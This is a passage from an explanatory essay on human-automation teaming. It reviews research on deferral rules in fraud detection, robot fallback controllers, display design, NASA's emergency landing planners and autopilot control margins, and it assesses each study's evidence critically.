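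| | Correct with the old rule | Correct with the best new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 940 | 940 |
| Fraudsters change tactics, and the model is right about only 60% of routine purchases | 660 | 860, if the analyst checks everything |
| A new analyst is right about only 60% of difficult purchases | 880 | 900, if the model decides everything |

Both new rules may be unworkable in practice. The analyst may not have time to check five times as many purchases. The model may not be able to take back the difficult ones either, because joint training lets it specialise in the cases it keeps and do badly on the rest. Leitão and colleagues point out that a system trained this way becomes brittle if the analysts are temporarily unavailable.

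Retraining is difficult too. The method needs a human judgement on every training case, but once the system is in use, analysts see only the cases it sends them. These are not a random sample, so they reveal little about how an analyst would handle the others. The company also never learns whether a purchase it declined was fraudulent. After analysing how the methods work, but without running an experiment, Leitão and colleagues concluded in 2022 that learning to defer could not be updated with the data that normal operation produces.

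They suggest training the deferral rule separately, after the main model, so that the model stays competent on all cases. They also suggest reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions and can work with incomplete data. Both were untested research directions at the time.

A company could get some of the missing evidence by sending the analyst a few randomly chosen routine purchases and checking what happened to them. In a sample of 20, the model should make about one mistake if it is still 95 per cent accurate, and about eight if its accuracy has fallen to 60 per cent. The check takes up the analyst's time, but it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

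### Falling back on a simpler controller

When a robot has to act before anyone can take over, it can switch to a fallback controller, which does something simpler and supposedly safer, such as stopping. Designers have to decide what triggers the switch. In *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025), a robot compares each camera image with stored images of normal operation and treats the new image as an anomaly if it differs too much from even the closest stored one.

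A robot can still succeed when an image is unusual. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) tested how well anomalies predict failure by varying the conditions around a real robot. If a detector flagged 30 per cent of the images taken at the start of each attempt, the predicted success rate was 70 per cent. These predictions were wrong by an average of 20 percentage points for one control program and 21 for another. A robot that switched to its fallback whenever predicted success fell below 70 per cent would therefore often switch unnecessarily, or continue when it should have switched.

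*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) adds a slower check to reduce this problem. A fast detector looks for anything unusual, and a language model then assesses whether it is dangerous enough to need a safety response. Beddow and colleagues included this system, called AESOP, in their crane tests. On a scale where random alarms scored 0.17, it scored 0.47 with precise motion tracking but only 0.24 with noisy camera data. They argue that such methods analyze what is in a scene and can miss a weakening motor, which barely changes how the scene looks. The crane tests measured only whether AESOP detected the faults, not whether it would have chosen a safe response.

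The fallback has its own small world model. A float switch that starts the standby pump at low water needs no estimate of pump wear, but it still depends on the assumption that adding water is safe. At the cracked reservoir, it would feed the leak. The Cruise car was also following a cautious procedure when it pulled over after the collision, but stopping would have been safer for the pedestrian underneath.

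## Design research: helping people see past the filter and redirect the automation

A fallback controller can be as wrong about the world as the program it replaces, and a system that monitors its own assumptions can check only those that somebody wrote down. Researchers in human-automation teaming think no model is complete, so people must be able to see when the automation's model doesn't fit the world and then change what the automation does. They design automated systems to coordinate with people, so that each can follow and redirect the other's work.

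In design research, observability is how well a display lets people extract meaning from data, including things they were not looking for. Directability is how easily people can change what the automation attends to, assumes or does.

In slides from 2015, Woods gives people the job of repairing the "context gap" between a literal-minded machine's model and its surroundings. *Human Automation Teaming*, a NASA paper, explains why a supervisor at the end of the process isn't enough. Designers have often added people to oversee brittle automation, but unlike team members, who would have followed the work from the start, these people are usually out of the loop when the automation hands over a problem it can't solve.

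*Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to drones that help in emergencies. It defines observability more narrowly, as the visibility of the machine's progress and the human's actions. This visibility isn't enough to expose an invalid model, because a drone could accurately report that it has searched 80 per cent of a river bank while the missing swimmer is on the other bank.

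Directability also has to let people change the right part of the system. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a tug-of-war, in which the pilots pulled the nose up and MCAS pushed it down again. The pilots were opposing the software's output, but its reliance on the angle sensor needed to change.

One objection to teaming is that people have outdated models too. Suppose that after a change in a plant, an aid misreads one situation in ten and its operator misreads one in five. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one situation in fifty. But an operator who always overrides the aid will be wrong in one situation in five, twice as often as the aid alone. And if the operator learned about the plant from the aid's screen, their errors may coincide, and the operator would then never catch the aid's mistakes. The case for teaming therefore depends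 on whether the display gives people evidence that the aid has not already interpreted and helps them work out whether the aid or the operator is right.

### Showing what the filter would drop

A simple graph could provide such evidence at the reservoir. It would plot the measured water level over the level that the aid's equation predicts, and show in grey the hours when the pumps are off instead of leaving them out. The equation predicts a fall of 72 centimetres in six hours with the pumps off, but with the crack, the level falls by 96. The operator would see a gap of 24 centimetres after every six-hour pause, even though nobody had programmed a rule about leaks.

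In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) tested whether information about the surroundings helps people as much as an explanation of the AI's advice. Their 180 online participants each played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and had to decide whether to land a probe. They studied six charts of the proposed flight path, made an initial decision, saw whether the AI agreed, and then made a final decision. The AI was right in 60 per cent of cases and failed in particular weather conditions.

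One group had only the charts and the AI's verdict. A second group first saw three screens about navigation, the atmosphere and the probe's entry angle. A third received a one-sentence explanation of each verdict, and a fourth had both. The first group's final decisions were right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for the others. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups that received help.

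Participants who saw the context screens were better at working out when the AI failed. Those who had only explanations changed their decisions to match the AI's slightly more often. The evidence for this second difference is weaker than the table suggests, because the printed test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, not "far below 0.0001", and the test covers all four groups together. Whatever help they had, participants still accepted wrong advice in roughly 40 per cent of cases.

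The experiment also favored the context screens, because the AI's failures depended on the weather and one of the screens showed the weather. A designer who doesn't know which variable will matter in the future can't ensure that a screen shows it. The data for the first two groups also came from earlier experiments, so differences between the batches of participants could have affected the comparison.

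Designers built filters because more data take more attention to read. Participants reported more mental demand with any kind of help than with none. They also took longer, mainly when the researchers made them classify each chart as good, bad or uncertain. The usual reply is that well-organised data take less effort to read, and Srivastava and Feigh have some evidence for this. In one of their earlier experiments, context still helped when they presented it in abstract form or in overwhelming detail. But participants in this series made one decision at a time, and in the 2024 comparison they had no time limit, so we can infer little from the results about an operator with thirty aircraft to watch.

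An easier option is to tell people where the aid tends to go wrong. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, cite a 2025 study whose title gives its main result, *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*. A general warning could help where the notes on individual patients in the nurse experiment did not. If nurses know that a model does badly on patients with kidney disease, they know when to rely on their own judgement. But designers can describe only the weaknesses they have found, so on the day the reservoir floor cracked, a list of the aid's known weaknesses would not have included leaks.

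### Criticising a plan instead of proposing one

In the flight-planning experiment, some pilots accepted a poor route that the computer had proposed at the start. With a critiquing aid, the person works on the problem first, and the program comments on steps that conflict with its rules.

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a critiquing program with medical technologists, who identify the antibodies in patients' blood. Technologists who used the program misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four cases than those who had no decision support (p < 0.000005).

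A tiny p-value doesn't measure how many mistakes the program prevented, and comparing the program with no help doesn't show whether criticism works better than a recommendation. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology (2020)* addresses this question by comparing how alternative designs for the same laboratory task affect the user.

A critic also relies on a world model, which may be invalid. If the critic at the reservoir modelled only a healthy pump and a worn one, it would object when an operator correctly diagnosed a leak, because the computed output of 80 points to wear. It would not object if the operator wrongly diagnosed wear, since its model leads to the same diagnosis. Critiquing still has an advantage when the operator diagnoses the leak, because they can weigh the objection against their own reasons. An operator who began with the aid's diagnosis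 might never have considered a leak.

The method also saves less work than a recommendation, because the person still has to solve the problem. The extra work may be acceptable in a laboratory, where a wrong answer can harm a patient and a technologist has time to reconsider. It would be much harder to justify for a task that people do hundreds of times a day.

### NASA's landing planner

NASA has tested several teaming ideas on software that helps aircraft in trouble. Dao (2015) describes its Emergency Landing Planner, which recommends landing sites and explains the main risks of each. NASA later built the same method into a planner for ground staff who support many aircraft at once.

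Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, asked 12 airline pilots to play this ground role. In each of six scenarios, each pilot had to find new airports for six aircraft under time pressure. The basic version of the planner gave only a recommendation with some facts about the runway. A second version added the probability of landing successfully on the first attempt, and a third added written reasons. In every version, pilots could open the weather broadcasts and approach charts behind the recommendation.

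As the planner revealed more, pilots trusted it more and checked it less. They opened the weather or the charts for 62 to 65 per cent of recommendations with the basic version, and for 28 to 44 per cent with the other two. For low-risk aircraft, they looked at other airports in 74 per cent of cases with the basic version, and in 38 and 37 per cent with the others. For high-risk aircraft, that share stayed between 73 and 78 per cent. The written reasons seem to have made little difference to checking once pilots had the probability.

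Sadler and colleagues count the higher trust and reduced checking as benefits of transparency. That is reasonable if the planner is right. In these scenarios, the planner's first choice was always the best available according to its own risk calculation, and none tested what would happen if that calculation was wrong. Explanations can discourage the checking that would expose an invalid model. For example, a pilot who sees a reassuring probability and doesn't open the weather report won't find a detail that the calculation ignored.

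A later trial gave people more control. Four airline dispatchers and two pilots each monitored up to 30 aircraft in two 50-minute scenarios, one with teaming features and one without. Brandt, Lachter and colleagues describe the features in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*. The operator chose a "play", such as a medical emergency, and the software displayed a checklist that divided the tasks between the operator and the automation. It also ranked airports using preset weights for factors such as distance, fuel and medical care. The operator could see the factors, move a slider to change a weight and rerun the ranking.

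In one example, the planner ranked Cheyenne above Denver for a sick passenger. Denver's airport was closer to the aircraft, but Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the runway. An operator who thought arriving quickly mattered more could raise the weight on flight time and see whether the ranking changed.

All six participants preferred the version with teaming features. They also rated their confidence in the airports they chose higher with that version, at 7.8 on a nine-point scale compared with 6.3. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues recorded the same people's behavior, using cameras to measure where each participant looked during a change of flight plan.

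| Average seconds per change of flight plan | With teaming features | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the planner | 53.6 | 27.5 |
| Looking at the traffic map | 38.0 | 20.7 |
| Looking at other displays | 9.6 | 15.5 |
| Total | 101.2 | 63.7 |

The teaming features made each change take about 37 seconds longer, although participants rated their workload as lower. When participants didn't touch the sliders, they still looked at the planner for 41.9 seconds, so they probably spent most of the extra time in those cases reading.

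The third row matters most when the planner's model is invalid. Participants spent less time on the flight instruments, airport charts and wider map, which could have shown them something the planner had missed. With six people, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.06), but it is consistent with the reduced checking in the earlier trial. Strybel and colleagues leave open whether the extra time led to better decisions. Until someone measures that, the participants' higher confidence is hard to interpret.

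Five of the six participants used the sliders to change the weight on distance when a fire broke out in a lavatory, but only one changed any weight in the medical emergency. If most operators correct the same setting in the same situation, the preset is probably wrong, and designers could use a log of such corrections to find outdated assumptions.

Sliders can change only the importance of factors the planner already includes. Suppose the operator hears that Cheyenne's trauma centre has closed for the night. Lowering the weight on medical care would make hospitals count for less everywhere. The operator needs to correct one fact about one town, or abandon the ranking and choose an airport by hand. Schrills and Franke allow for this in their model, where people contribute information as well as goals. Their example is a program that uses health data to predict the resources an emergency patient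 will need, while the staff know that the patient doesn't speak the local language and will need extra help. They present the model as a framework for designers and say it still needs testing.

NASA has since extended the work beyond airliners. Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) ran an exploratory simulation of a teaming assistant for a person operating several small drones in firefighting.

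### Events too fast for a person

A display that takes 101 seconds to use would have been little help on flight 447, where the continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Supporters of teaming reply that people should see trouble coming, so that they do most of their thinking before the emergency.

One tool Woods proposes for this is the "What's Next Diagram", which shows what each piece of automation will do next, given everything else that is going on. On flight 447, such a diagram might have shown the pilots that the flight director bars could return by themselves and call for a climb.

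The idea suits invalid models well because the diagram predicts actions from only the automation's rules and inputs, so it can be correct even when the automation's model of the world is wrong. The pilot can then compare the coming action with what the situation requires. But the diagram could not have predicted when the ice would clear from the probes. It would also be harder to draw for a program that learned its behaviour from data and has no short list of rules. Woods says custom examples exist but engineers lack tools for producing the diagrams at scale. He reports no trial that measures whether the diagrams help.

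Researchers have done more testing on signals of the room left for manoeuvre. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, start from the problem that autopilots disengage when they can no longer cope, which may return control to the pilot at the worst possible time. They want the pilot to see how close the autopilot is to its limits. For one control surface, the remaining room is

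1 − |deflection|/maximum deflection

Suppose an aircraft's elevator can move 20 degrees in either direction and the autopilot is using 8 of them, leaving 60 per cent of the travel in that direction. Damage then halves the elevator's effect, so the autopilot needs 16 degrees to do the same work. The aircraft stays on course and most of the pilot's instruments look normal, but only 20 per cent of the travel remains. A signal showing the remaining travel exposes a problem that the autopilot's compensation would otherwise hide.

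In the simpler of the two designs that Eraslan and colleagues tested, the pilot watches this signal and takes over when too little room remains. In the other design, the autopilot keeps flying and the pilot supplies two numbers. One is an estimate of how effective the damaged controls still are, which directly corrects the autopilot's model of the aircraft. The other, μ, determines how much performance to give up in order to keep some control in reserve. When the autopilot requests a deflection beyond a chosen limit, the software reduces it to

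(requested deflection + μ × limit)/(1 + μ)

If the limit is 15 degrees and the autopilot requests 19, a μ of 1 gives 17 degrees and a μ of 3 gives 16. A higher μ leaves more room for the next disturbance, but the aircraft follows its planned path less closely.

In simulations, an airline pilot with 2,600 flying hours and several university students tried the designs. The aircraft stayed closer to its intended path and kept more room for manoeuvre than with the existing arrangements. This is encouraging evidence that a person can improve an automated controller without replacing it. However, the researchers simulated a loss of control effectiveness, for which the autopilot's equations already had a term, so the pilot only had to supply a number and did not have to discover a missing cause.

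The signal also covers only one kind of limit. On flight 447, the controls were working, but the sensors gave false airspeeds. Some events also happen too fast for any of these methods. The Cruise car had no driver and only a few seconds in which to move or stay put, so its designers had to make that decision in advance.

### Fourteen heuristics for joint activity

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, December 2025) turned much of this thinking into fourteen rules of thumb for designers. The researchers, two of whom (Morey and Rayo) had also run the nurse experiment, reviewed 120 articles and drew up a set of requirements. Eight practitioners used the requirements to evaluate five designs, and the researchers then revised the requirements. Thirteen other practitioners, with one to 25 years of experience, each evaluated two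 technologies. They scored each rule from 1 ("clearly violated") to 5 ("clearly applied") and commented on its wording, which led to another revision.

| Purpose | What the heuristics ask designers to do |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Make signals easy to identify and tell apart; arrange data so that events form visible patterns |
| Making sense of them | Match the display to the complexity and uncertainty of the world; show data beside past values, forecasts and related data |
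| Adapting | Use the least assertive technology that will do; let people take full control; let them vary how involved they are |
| Changing perspective | Show the big picture and the details together; make it easy to move between views |
| Coordinating | Explain how the machine generally turns data into outputs; explain its current decision; make modes and mode changes clear; make its behaviour predictable; show where it is out of line with the world |

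Assertiveness here means how strongly a technology intrudes on a person's work. At the lowest level, it does nothing. At successively higher levels, it displays data neutrally, highlights some of them, recommends something, interrupts the user, blocks further work or takes over. Jalaeian and colleagues put filtering on the same level as recommending. Like advice, a filter imposes the program's criteria for what matters, though it may feel less intrusive because the user sees nothing happen.

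Some of the heuristics conflict. Designers should organise data without reducing them, but also prevent a flood of signals from hiding the important ones. The paper's guidance on uncertainty helps a little. Numbers, icons and pop-up messages suit simple, predictable settings, while graphs that are always visible suit complex and uncertain ones. But the designer has to know which kind of setting the aid is in, and that can change.

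The practitioners' comments helped make the heuristics clearer and easier to use, but they don't show that displays which follow the heuristics lead to fewer mistakes. Jalaeian and colleagues say the heuristics still need empirical evaluation, though other experiments provide evidence on some of them. The Mars experiment supports showing data in context. The results for explaining a single decision are mixed. Explanations helped in the Mars experiment, made no significant difference for the nurses, and were associated with less checking among NASA's pilots.

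The last heuristic in the table deals directly with invalid models. It requires a display to show how the automation's model differs from the world, even when the automation cannot detect the difference. Designers cannot guarantee this for mismatches nobody foresaw. The more modest practical advice is to show what the automation has concluded beside the data it used and other data it didn't use, so that people can spot conflicts themselves.

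Displays can also show what nobody is measuring. In their advice on general explanations, Jalaeian and colleagues ask for displays that distinguish data available to both people and the automation, data available to only one of them, and data available to neither. The reservoir screen could have permanently displayed "Leakage: not measured". This would have been easy to add and would have given the operator a reason to walk round the outside wall.
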